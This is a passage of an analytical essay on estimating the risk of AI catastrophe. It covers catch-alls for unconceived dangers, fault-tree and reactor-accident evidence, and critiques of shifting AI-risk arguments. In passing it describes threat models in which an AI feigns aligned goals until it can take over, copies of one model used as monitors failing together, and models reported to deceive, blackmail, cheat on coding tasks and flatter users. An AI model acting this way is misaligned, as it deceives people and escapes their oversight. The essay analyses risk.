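Suppose the forecaster in the running example reached the 20% estimate by considering only known safeguards. If some unforeseen safeguard has a one in five chance of stopping any given catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe from each listed danger falls by a fifth, and the estimate falls to 16%. A forecaster who adds a catch-all for unconceived dangers but makes no allowance for unconceived safeguards corrects the estimate only upward.

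Dangers can strike even if nobody has thought of them, whereas most safeguards do nothing until somebody invents them and puts them to use in time. There are exceptions, such as an unknown physical limit on what a dangerous AI system could do. Safeguards can also backfire. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of dams and levees, which made people feel safe enough to build on flood plains. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss increased.

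### When "something else happened" is a reasonable doubt

Criminal courts also have to decide whether a list of possibilities is complete. Defendants sometimes argue that something else happened, without saying what. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, asks when such an argument should prevent a conviction.

Suppose someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A burglary would explain all of this, but "something else happened" explains none of it. Even a story about dancing aliens offers some explanation of the mess. If courts chose only the best explanation, they would never choose "something else", however likely it was. Jellema also doubts that anyone can give "something else" a meaningful probability, a dispute that came up earlier with the rules for the catch-all.

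The solution is to ask a different question. Nobody can say how an unknown scenario would change the verdict, but a court can often judge whether investigators have probably missed one. Jellema proposes four kinds of evidence:

- **The investigation.** A long, open-minded and imaginative search is less likely to have missed something.
- **The known scenarios.** If none of them explains the facts well, there is probably a better one.
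- **The evidence.** Scarce evidence offers few hints about what else could have happened, and a mass of poor evidence can be misleading.
- **The difficulty of the case.** Investigators are more likely to miss something in a complicated case.

A good investigation is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify concluding that no explanation is missing. If a robber has confessed and the robbery is on camera, even a lazy detective can be right to look no further. But when witnesses conflict and many loose ends remain, a detective may have good reason to suspect a missing explanation even after searching hard for one.

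Someone who claims that AI is safe because A, B and C have failed is in the prosecutor's position. By Jellema's criteria, it is reasonable to doubt this claim, because the case is difficult and there is little direct evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. The second criterion is harder to apply, because a future catastrophe, unlike a crime, has left no facts to explain. The closest equivalent to such facts may be strange behaviour in existing AI systems that no known mechanism explains.

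This doubt may still be small. Legal scholars have suggested that a conviction requires a 90%, 95% or even 99% probability of guilt. In the running example, refuting A, B and C raises "no catastrophe" to 94%, which would meet only the lowest of these standards. Courts set a high standard because they consider convicting an innocent person much worse than acquitting a guilty one. That is a reason to be careful about acting on the 94%, but not to lower it. Jellema's doubt also applies to a forecaster who is 95% sure of catastrophe, who may have overlooked some way for things to go well.

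### What a long search shows

If people search for alternatives for years and find none, there may not be many to find. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search is at least some evidence for the theory that has no known rivals. They were thinking of theories that physicists can't yet test, such as string theory. Their main assumptions are roughly these:

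- The more alternatives exist, the less likely scientists are to find none.
- The more alternatives exist, the less likely it is that the known theory is right.
- The failed search bears on the theory only through what it suggests about the number of alternatives.
- How hard alternatives are to find does not depend on how many there are.

T is the claim that the theory fits all past and future observations, and F is the fact that scientists have found no alternative. The theorem is that P(T | F) > P(T). It holds even for people who think there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain there are.

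The increase may be tiny, since the search may have failed only because the problem was too hard. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that ten serious AI dangers remain undescribed or that none do, and researchers then search and find none. If there were ten, the researchers had a 90% chance of finding at least one if dangers are easy to find, and a 10% chance if they are hard to find.

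| Forecaster's view of the search beforehand | Probability that no dangers remain, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly easy | 50% | 91% |
| Equally likely to be easy or hard | 50% | 67% |
| Certainly hard | 50% | 53% |

The forecaster in the middle row should also raise their probability that the search is hard from 50% to 63%. Dawid and colleagues suggest that a field's track record can help settle the question. If scientists have often confirmed similar theories, there were probably few alternatives to those theories, and there may be few to the new one. AI forecasters have no such record, since nobody has been able to compare a list of mechanisms with an actual AI catastrophe.

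The evidence may also take too long to arrive. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that if a theory stays stable for a long time despite vigorous attempts to find rivals, this could eventually show that few rivals exist. But scientists may not live to see that evidence, like masons who began a cathedral and died before it was finished. A forecaster concerned with the years before 2100 cannot wait several generations to learn whether a list of dangers was complete.

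A search that keeps finding new mechanisms suggests that more remain. Each discovery also removes one mechanism from the undescribed remainder, so an estimate of what is left should depend on whether discoveries are tailing off. Suppose the mechanisms researchers find in three successive years account for 2, 1 and 0.5 percentage points of catastrophe probability. If this pattern continues, all future discoveries will total another 0.5 points. If each year's discoveries instead account for a full point, there is no sign of an end, and a 5% catch-all for undescribed mechanisms would be used up in five years.

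A danger should count as new only if its mechanism is new. Dawid and colleagues count theories as the same if they differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, because such variations are easy to invent. Similarly, a plague released by a different group of terrorists is not a new danger.

Vivid scenarios can also make a danger seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Slovic and colleagues report that this happened in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists working with it warned that newly created organisms might escape, and the public at first praised them for their caution. But the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people began to treat a hypothetical danger as if it already existed in the laboratories.

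### Counting the kinds seen only once

Statisticians have a simple formula for estimating how much of a collection is still missing. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on breaking German codes. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases

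Suppose a safety team has recorded 40 incidents with AI systems and sorted them into eight kinds. Five kinds occurred 15, 10, 6, 4 and 2 times, and the other three occurred once each. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 3/40, or 7.5%.

This works because each of the 40 incidents can be treated as if it were the next one. When each is set aside in turn, 37 are of a kind that also appears among the other 39. The remaining three are the only ones of their kind, so each would have surprised somebody who had seen all the rest. If the next incident comes from the same source as the first 40, it should be a surprise about 3 times in 40.

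The formula gives no estimate for existential catastrophes because none has occurred, which leaves zero divided by zero. The team cannot wait for more data, because a single catastrophe could leave nobody to record it. The team could use smaller incidents instead, but the 7.5% would then be the chance that the next incident is of a new kind, whether or not it does any harm. Even that figure assumes that the next incident resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if companies keep releasing systems with new abilities.

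The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the incidents. If it splits a kind with two incidents into two separate kinds, five kinds have occurred exactly once, and the estimate rises from 7.5% to 12.5%. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* raises the related objection that no simple definition of a "relevant" overlooked theory makes Stanford's argument as strong as he needs.

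Forecasters could apply the formula to opinions rather than events. If 40 experts each named the AI danger that worried them most, and three named a danger that nobody else did, the next expert would have about a 7.5% chance of naming a new one. This would help check whether a list includes the dangers experts already know about. But experts read each other's work, so their answers are not independent, and a danger no expert can conceive of would never appear in the survey.

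### The car that would not start

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment on how well people notice what is missing from a list. They used a *fault tree* of reasons a car might not start. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can fail, and engineers also use it to calculate the risk of accidents. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

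Some students saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have added those causes' share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated one version of the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the missing branches |
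|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" in the first version and 28% in the second, while the mechanics moved 41%. Both groups assigned the rest to the branches they could see. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. An incomplete list can therefore make the listed causes seem more important and the total risk seem smaller.

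The figures in the last column come from what other participants said when they saw the full tree, so they measure consistency rather than accuracy. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) set out to test three possible reasons for the shortfall. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

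The mechanics' figure for "other" was about half what it should have been. If the forecaster in the running example has made an error of the same size, the catch-all should be half of the total danger instead of a quarter. With A, B and C still totalling 15 points, the catch-all would rise from 5 points to 15, and the estimate would be 30% instead of 20%. This correction is only an illustration, because the experimenters knew that they had removed large branches, and nobody knows whether any large branch is missing from the list of AI dangers. The experiment is evidence that a catch-all is likely to be too small when something important is missing, but it is weaker evidence that anything is missing.

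### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the ways it could begin and spread, giving each step a probability, and combining the results. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared such estimates with a database of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents. Events that cost more than $1 billion had happened about a hundred times as often as the estimates implied.

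The paper also counts three to five cases of reactor core damage in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). That is one case every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. At this rate, a fleet of 400 reactors would have a case of core damage about once every 5 to 12 years.

Missing mechanisms may not explain the whole hundredfold gap. Engineers may also have underestimated how often the listed failures would happen or how much they would cost. Accidents this large are rare enough for luck to affect the comparison, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

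Sometimes the failures were already on the list, but a link between them was missing. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. If five systems each fail 1% of the time, independently, all five will fail together one time in ten billion. A one in a thousand chance of a fire that destroys them all makes that joint failure ten million times as likely. AI monitoring systems that are copies of one model, with the same blind spots, could also fail together.

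Slovic and colleagues report a similar conclusion from an official review of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment published in 1975. The reviewers were certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

Engineers can avoid this problem when they have enough past cases to count. About 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, according to Slovic and colleagues. That figure includes failures from causes that nobody anticipated, so engineers don't need to add a separate catch-all for them. It also reflects every safeguard that worked, whether or not the designers had thought of it. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such count, so they must estimate the undiscovered dangers and the undiscovered safeguards separately.

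## When the reasons change and the conclusion stays

Forecasters can also learn from how earlier arguments about AI catastrophe have held up. Several prominent ones have lost support since the early 2010s, yet researchers in the field that grew up around them still consider the danger serious. That may be reasonable, since one argument can fail while others survive. But their worry may never have depended on the arguments, in which case the remaining ones deserve less trust.

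### How the case for worrying about AI changed

In February 2019 Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how the case had shifted. Early arguments, above all those in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, started from the problem of giving an AI system the right goals. According to Adamczewski, they also assumed that AI would become superhuman in a sudden jump, and several of the book's claims depended on this:

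- A single AI system could get far enough ahead of all the others to take over the world.
- Developers could not solve the problem by trial and error.
- An AI system could pretend to share human goals until it was too strong to stop. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try the same thing and get caught.

Later arguments did not depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that if companies deploy badly aligned AI throughout the economy, human values will slowly lose their influence over the future, even if the technology improves gradually. Others worried about people misusing AI, about war between great powers, or about competition forcing everyone to give up things they value. Adamczewski found these arguments less detailed than the early ones. He also thought that misuse, war and competition would rarely cause an existential catastrophe,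 and that Christiano and Grace had not settled whether their scenario would count as one. People were still concerned about AI after they stopped assuming a jump, but the case for *existential* catastrophe had become weaker.

Some readers of *Superintelligence* dispute this history. They remember the book as arguing that progress would be very fast once AI matched humans, which doesn't require a jump. If they are right, the argument critics have retired is partly one that Bostrom didn't make.

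Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, approached the same change from a different direction. At a conference that year, Ngo was struck by how much people's reasons for worrying differed, and identified at least six arguments that a person could accept one at a time:

1. A superintelligent AI will maximize some goal, and nobody can write down a goal that captures human values.
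2. Even if people knew the right goal, they wouldn't know how to make an AI pursue it.
3. AI systems will come to run the economy, and competition will punish anyone who slows down to align them.
4. No human is safe with absolute power, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values could still ruin the future.
5. People may use AI to build terrible weapons or permanent dictatorships, or cause a disaster by mistake.
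6. AI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to steer.

Ngo thought that several arguments for a conclusion usually make it more likely to be true, but that weak arguments are easy to invent and one strong argument is worth more than many weak ones. He wrote that if a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", meaning reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants.

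He later decided that the first three arguments and a strong version of the sixth were aspects of a single argument, that humans control the world because they are the most intelligent species and AI would make them the second most intelligent. He also stopped regarding the fourth as an AI safety problem. How much the reasons have changed therefore depends partly on how one counts them.

### The suspicion and the replies to it

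The economist Robin Hanson suggests asking people who worry about AI whether they know anyone who agrees with them for the same reasons. He once polled his Twitter followers on why democracy is good, and their votes split fairly evenly among four answers. If people who believe in AI risk are divided in the same way, they agree on the conclusion without sharing an argument that could persuade anyone else.

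A poll like Hanson's allows only one vote per person, though, so the voters might all accept all four reasons and disagree only about which is best. To learn whether people who worry about AI really disagree, researchers would have to ask them which arguments they find plausible as well as which one they find strongest.

Matthew Barnett, who had criticized MIRI in the dispute over specifying human values, has taken the suspicion further. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is "no standard argument to respond to". Barnett and Ege Erdil reportedly also see motivated reasoning in the many different arguments people give for the same conclusion. Erdil contrasts this with economists, who mostly give the same few reasons for opposing tariffs.

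Forecasts of human-level AI may be a closer comparison than tariffs, since economists have a vast amount of data about tariffs and nobody has any about superintelligence. A decade ago, some researchers expected human-level AI to come from systems that learned by playing games, and others expected it to come from a program that would rewrite itself. Many were wrong about the route, but they shared the belief that computers were getting more powerful and that intelligence was a kind of computation, and that belief held up better. People who expect AI to be safe also disagree about why. Some think alignment is easy, and others think people can control even a badly aligned system.

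Barnett and colleagues make a more serious charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. They say the two failed to predict how easy it would be to make language models behave in a friendly way, and have always argued afterwards that the new evidence fits their theory. Under Bayes' rule, no observation can raise or lower the probability of a theory that fits every observation equally well. If the charge is right, Yudkowsky and Soares can't cite AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks or flattering users as evidence that training produces alien drives, as they do in the online material for their book. Barnett and colleagues add that all these behaviours are distinctly human.

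Defenders answer that the theory is mainly about systems much more capable than today's, so today's systems can't test it. That may be true, but then confidence in the theory has to come from its abstract reasoning alone.

Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, replied to Ngo's warning by pointing out that the field's founders had worried about much more than maximizers from the beginning. Ngo then gave three possible explanations for the change in arguments. Newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments, rejected them and come up with others. The original advocates might have changed their minds. Or they might have believed the same things all along and changed only their emphasis. Ngo considered the first two weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

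Dai objected that a field studying a real danger would also go through some changes of this kind, and that this field had gone through no more than one would expect. Ngo answered that he had found more than he expected. The changes are evidence against the danger only to the extent that they are more likely if the danger is imaginary. Both can be right, because two people who expected different amounts of change should respond differently to the same history.

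It also matters whether new arguments replace the old ones or refine them. Ben Garfinkel, an AI policy researcher and prominent critic of the early arguments, accepts their premises that an AI system could combine high intelligence with almost any goal and that power would help it achieve most goals. He thinks these premises fall far short of establishing a high risk, although people often treated them as nearly enough. The premise of a sudden, localized jump, by contrast, may be wrong. Adding the missing steps to an incomplete argument refines it, but someone who had treated the argument as complete should still lower their risk estimate until those steps have some support.

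Ngo gives an example, which he credits to Beth Barnes, of a sound concern held for both good and bad reasons. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, a person could have feared that governments would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that they would destabilize politics, or that they would start a much larger chain reaction than their makers intended. The last fear was wrong, but the weapons are still dangerous. However, we choose this example knowing how it turned out, and a similar list could have supported a fear that proved unfounded.

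Not everyone who gave up the early arguments has kept the same conclusion. Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarizes interviews with four researchers who found the traditional arguments fairly unconvincing and a sudden jump fairly unlikely, and who were all more optimistic that people would solve the problem. These cases show that some people's estimates depended on the arguments, but not how common this response is, since the interviewers were talking to optimists.

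### Treating arguments as draws from a source

Suppose critics have refuted three of someone's six arguments. One way to decide how far to trust the remaining three is to treat all six as coming from the same source, such as a research field, and estimate what proportion of that source's arguments are sound. Nobody knows this proportion in advance, so a forecaster starts with a range of possible values and revises it each time an argument is tested.

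Statisticians often describe such a range with a *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b). The forecaster's expected reliability at the start is a / (a + b). After s arguments have passed their tests and f have failed, it becomes:

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The two starting numbers work like imaginary earlier results. With Beta(2,2), the forecaster begins as if two arguments had already passed and two had failed, and expects a reliability of 50%. After three real failures, this falls to 2/7, or about 29%. The size of the fall depends on how much confidence the forecaster had in the initial 50%:

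| Starting distribution | Expected reliability before | After three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), almost no opinion | 50% | 20% |
| Beta(2,2), a weak opinion | 50% | 29% |
| Beta(10,10), a firm opinion | 50% | 43% |

Lower confidence in the remaining arguments can reduce a catastrophe estimate even if nobody has examined them. Suppose a forecaster relies on a single untested argument, and would put the risk at 40% if it is sound and 5% if it isn't. The estimate is 22.5% if the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and falls to about 15% if that chance drops to 29%.

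A long list of remaining arguments offers some protection. Under Beta(2,2), the chance that at least one of three arguments is sound is 80% before any tests. After three other arguments have failed, it is still 58%. It would be 64% if the three remaining arguments were independent, each with a 29% chance of being sound. The actual figure is lower because all three come from the same source and are likely to fail together if that source is poor.

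### Where the model goes wrong

The calculation assumes that critics picked the three arguments at random, but they may start with the ones that look easiest to refute. If critics can tell exactly which of the six arguments are unsound and always test those first, three failures show only that at least three of the six were unsound.

| How critics chose which three of the six to test | Chance that each remaining argument is sound |
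|---|---|
| At random | 29% |
| Unsound arguments first | 60% |
| Sound arguments first | 0% |

In the middle row, confidence in the remaining arguments rises from 50% to 60% because critics have removed the bad ones. In the bottom row, critics would have tested any sound argument before an unsound one, so three failures mean that all six are unsound. No critic can sort arguments this well, but the table shows that the order in which arguments are tested matters more than the number of failures. Critics of AI risk have a reason to start with weak arguments, which are easier to refute, and a reason to start with the field's main argument, because refuting it attracts more attention.

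The model also counts failures separately even when they have the same cause. The sudden jump supported three of the claims Adamczewski found in *Superintelligence*. Someone who stops believing in the jump has learned that one premise was wrong, so counting three failures would exaggerate the evidence against the rest of the field's work. If the three count as one, expected reliability falls from 50% to 40%. Any remaining argument that depends on the jump should lose much more than that.

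The people who publish arguments are also a selected group. Suppose 1,000 people hear three worthless arguments for a danger, one after another. Each argument convinces half of those who hear it, and anyone who isn't convinced loses interest and leaves. The 125 people who remain all believe in the danger, and they write the fourth argument. They would probably have written one whether or not the danger was real, so its existence is almost no evidence of the danger. The argument itself may still be good, and an outsider can check it. Much the same is true of people who are sure that AI is safe and keep publishing refutations.

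Finally, critics can find a false premise in a threat argument today, but only a catastrophe could fully confirm the argument's prediction. A record that includes only complete successes and failures will therefore look bad for any future danger, real or not. Counting partial successes can help. For example, early writers on AI risk warned that AI systems might deceive people, and developers have since seen deception in tests. Counting that as one success alongside three failures would put expected reliability at 3/8, or 38%.

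A fall to 29% seems too large for the arguments in Adamczewski's history, because the failures overlap and some were changes in emphasis. But a forecaster who makes no reduction is assuming that the quality of a field's past arguments is no evidence about the quality of its current ones, which is hard to believe if the same people wrote both.

### Why dangers that resist analysis stay high

Even people who reason well may end up most worried about the dangers they understand least. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) imagines someone who hears of a possible danger and gives it a 10% chance of being a major risk, one that would lead to an existential catastrophe by default. If this person could learn much more about the danger, they would have a 90% chance of becoming less worried and a 10% chance of becoming far more worried, so the average would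 stay at 10%. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later.

People can learn about some dangers faster than others. Climate researchers have tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. Garfinkel observed that in 2022, researchers studying misaligned AI had rough analogies, ambiguous terms such as "objectives", and experiments on systems that played video games. Worry about climate change could therefore fall while worry about AI stayed the same, even if both dangers initially looked equally serious.

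Garfinkel thinks people who study existential risk may worry so much about AI largely because it is hard to analyse, but he doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. In reply to comments, he compared the situation to choosing between two slot machines. Nine machines in ten never pay out, the tenth always does, and players can't see whether they have won. One machine has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer, who will probably say it never pays out. The other has no markings, so its chance of paying out stays at 10%. The player should prefer the unmarked machine, even though it will probably turn out to be worthless too. Similarly, it can be right to keep worrying about AI while expecting that better-informed people will one day think the worry was excessive.

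This depends on 10% being a sensible starting estimate. A commenter on Garfinkel's post guessed that about 99% of the things that provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat" would turn out to pose a 1% risk on closer inspection. Even if the other 1% were certain doom, the starting estimate should be only 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%.

Garfinkel answered that he meant only the few most plausible dangers, perhaps nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. For something like the collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1%. He thought 10% was a reasonable starting estimate for someone who first heard about overpopulation in the 1960s or 1970s, when many serious people feared it, even though it turned out not to be a major risk.

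Another commenter thought the technology's power was enough to justify a high starting estimate, perhaps 50%, if AI is likely to surpass humans. Garfinkel noted that some people seem to start near 50% and ask for evidence that AI is safe, while others start low and ask for evidence that it isn't. When a danger is hard to analyse, later evidence can do little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. His defence therefore gives a reason to keep worrying but no way to work out how much.

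Researchers can now study AI systems that are far closer to the ones people fear than those available in 2022. Better understanding should therefore gradually become able to raise or lower estimates of AI risk, as it can for some other dangers.

### Thorstad's "regression to the inscrutable"

David Thorstad, who criticized the power-seeking theorems, sees the same pattern and draws a different conclusion. In *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, he describes a *regression to the inscrutable*, in which people who worry about existential risk place more and more of their confidence in the dangers with the least evidence. He goes through earthquakes, supervolcanoes, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war, and finds that none is likely to kill everyone. He agrees that if existential risk is high this century, most of it must come from exotic sources that are difficult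 to evaluate. But he sees no reason to accept that the risk is high. He says that when the more plausible stories failed, people should have sharply lowered their estimates for the exotic ones too.

Sophie Gibert, one of the interviewers, compares this with the *preface paradox*, in which an author believes every sentence in their book but admits in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. These attitudes seem inconsistent, yet both are reasonable. If someone checks the first 49 sentences of a 50-sentence book and finds no mistakes, the last sentence must be false only if they already know that the book contains a mistake. Otherwise, Thorstad says, the 49 correct sentences are poor evidence that the last one is false. Likewise, unless someone already knows that existential risk is high this century, he takes the fact that the better-understood dangers haven't held up as very good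 evidence that it is low.

People who shift their worry to unexamined dangers reason as if they knew a catastrophe was coming from somewhere. This is the same error as moving a refuted mechanism's probability into the catch-all. Gibert points out that an author has independent evidence that their book contains a mistake, since most books do, but nobody has independent evidence that one of the dangers on a list is real.

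Thorstad's claim that the remaining estimates should fall goes further than saying that they shouldn't rise. To see what it requires, take ten suspected dangers, each with a 10% chance of being a major risk. Researchers manage to analyse eight and find that all of them are minor. What this implies for the other two depends on what the forecaster believed at the start:

| Belief about the ten dangers | Chance that each unanalysed danger is major, before | After |
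|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them is major | 10% | 50% |
| Each has its own separate 10% chance | 10% | 10% |
| People who suggest such dangers are right about 10% of the time, but that figure is uncertain | 10% | 5.6% |

The top row shows the inference that Thorstad rejects, and the middle row shows Garfinkel's slot machines. The bottom row uses the reliability model again, with a starting distribution of Beta(1,9). Here the estimate falls, as Thorstad thinks it should, and it would fall further if the forecaster had been less sure about the 10%.

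The choice between the last two rows depends on whether the dangers have something in common. Astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids by counting asteroids, which has no bearing on how AI systems behave. But Thorstad can point to two links. Many of the same people have warned about several of these dangers using similar reasoning, and humans are hard to wipe out. Humans live all over the world and can respond to threats. Thorstad can name only one mammal species that has died out from a pandemic, a rat that lived on a single island. This resilience reduces the risk from many dangers, but it would help less against an AI that deliberately hunted down survivors, and not at all against one that took control permanently without killing anybody. It therefore seems right to lower the AI estimate somewhat, but lowering it a lot would require closer links than these.

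The interviewers also asked Thorstad whether everyone who gives a higher estimate is wrong, including experts who put existential risk this century at around 1 in 20. He said they more or less are. He notes that survey answers vary enormously, as they would if they were mostly noise, and that a few high answers can pull up the average. If nine people say 0.01% and one says 20%, the average is 2%, about 200 times what nine of the ten said. A median would avoid that problem but would still be unreliable if most of the answers were guesses.

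### Retreating to a more general claim

A person can also keep a conclusion by making it less specific. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects one familiar argument for AI catastrophe and defends a broader one. According to the familiar argument, AI systems trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and will therefore seek it at humanity's expense. Amodei objects that this is a vague argument with many hidden assumptions, not a proof. One of the most important, he says, is that an AI system will pursue a single narrow goal in a ruthlessly logical way. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from. Later training seems mostly to select among these personalities, and can also teach a model how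 to go about its tasks.

Amodei still thinks misaligned AI could destroy humanity. He argues that AI systems develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of it will be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines it has read about in science fiction, decide that humans deserve extinction for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate everyone else. It might also just have a power-hungry personality. He says his argument doesn't need a "specific narrow story", and he denies that misalignment can be shown from first principles to be inevitable, or even probable.

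Critics replied that the single goal was never a hidden assumption, because advocates of the older argument had defended it openly. Yudkowsky says he used examples of an AI that wants only paperclips because they are easier to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous, since it would still turn everything it could reach into whatever satisfied those wants most efficiently.

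This is a good answer to the complaint about having one goal, but a weaker answer to the complaint about *how* an AI pursues its goals, because the AI that wants staples is already assumed to pursue them without limit. Amodei's evidence is that current models don't pursue goals this way. His critics largely agree about current models, but expect developers to build more ruthless planners because such systems will get better results. Amodei's objection therefore seriously weakens the older argument as applied to systems trained like today's, but not as applied to systems that developers may build later.

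Refuting a specific claim lowers the probability of a general claim that includes it, just as ruling out one entry on a list of mechanisms lowers the total. Moving to the general claim looks safe because it can't be less probable than the specific one. "An AI system's motives cause a catastrophe" is true whenever "an AI system's desire for power causes a catastrophe" is true, and in other cases as well. But if 8 points of a forecaster's 12% for the general claim come from power-seeking, and someone shows that power-seeking can't cause a catastrophe, the forecaster can't stay at 12% just because the general claim hasn't been refuted.

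A very general argument may also not support any particular probability. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* reasons that AI will probably change the world extremely fast, that fast change is hard to steer when powerful groups want different things, and that the result could therefore be terrible for humanity. The essay deliberately does not specify where the danger would come from, and concludes only that a terrible outcome is possible. That is a reason to prepare for surprises. If a 20% estimate came from a detailed argument that later failed, it would be a mistake to keep the estimate and cite this essay as support instead.

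Some retreats to a general claim are legitimate, and three questions help to identify them. The first is whether the person held the general claim before the specific argument failed. Christiano's argument about gradual loss of influence was already in circulation when Adamczewski wrote, so someone who accepted it then could fall back on it later. A claim that appears only after the failure may still be true, but we should treat it like any newly described danger and take its probability from the catch-all, not from the failed argument.

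The general claim should also have its own evidence. Amodei's does, since he cites deception, blackmail, flattery and cheating in existing AI systems, none of which depends on the theory he rejects. This evidence is much stronger support for the claim that AI systems behave unpredictably than for the claim that their behaviour could kill everyone.

Lastly, the estimate should normally fall. Someone who relied on the specific argument, gave it up and still gives the same number needs to explain why. There can be a good reason, such as new evidence that arrived at the same time, or an estimate that never gave the argument much weight. Amodei is more optimistic than the advocates of the argument he rejects, as one would expect. But he presents his doubts as the result of more than a decade of work on AI, so his essay is a better example of the difference between two positions than of one person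 changing their mind.

### Past predictions of doom

Some sceptics pay little attention to arguments about AI risk because people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. These predictions are a biased reference class because anyone checking the record has to be alive. Every past prediction of human extinction must therefore have failed, even if a few of the dangers were serious.

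Many of the usual examples also don't belong in the class. Victorian doctors feared that the speed and shaking of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared the electric wires above their streets, one of which had killed a lineman in public view. Neither group expected humanity to die out. When a man sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider from creating a black hole, physicists broadly agreed that it was safe, whereas AI experts have no such agreement about AI. Computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent more than a decade fixing the date problem, so the warning about it wasn't a false alarm.

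The record of the people now warning about AI is more relevant. Thorstad recalls in the interview with Pierson and Gibert that Yudkowsky once feared that self-replicating nanobots would destroy humanity. Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI to build a superintelligence as the only defence, and later came to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. When the interviewers mention that people worried about existential risk had warned of pandemics before COVID-19, Thorstad replies that they had warned of pandemics that could end humanity, which COVID-19 was not. This record is a fair reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence, and perhaps to that of people who got their views from him. It has little bearing on someone who reached a similar conclusion independently.

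Few warnings about AI have strictly failed, because few gave a date that has passed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be shown to be too early until 2043. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates. An undated warning can never become a false alarm, so it doesn't become more credible with each year that passes.

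## Whether updates may be larger in one direction

Suppose a research team sets out to refute mechanism A, the largest described danger in the running example. If the team succeeds, the forecaster's estimate should fall from 20% to 13%. If it fails, the estimate should rise at least slightly above 20%, even if nobody has offered a new argument for A, because A has survived an attempt at refutation that would have lowered the estimate had it succeeded.

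This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that expected future estimates must average out to today's. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first product is the probability of H and E together, and the second is the probability of H without E. They add up to P(H) because E either occurs or doesn't. P(H) is therefore a weighted average of the estimates with and without E, and an average can't be lower or higher than all the numbers that go into it. So if A's survival would raise the estimate, its refutation must lower it.

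Yudkowsky, who named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), points out that people can therefore test a theory but can't set out to confirm it. They should not expect any investigation to make them more confident in the theory, on average, than they are now.

Strictly speaking, the rule applies to observations, and finding a flaw in an argument is a logical discovery that a perfect reasoner would have made at the start. But someone who doesn't know whether an argument is sound can treat the critics' verdict like any other new information.

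### How unequal the steps can be

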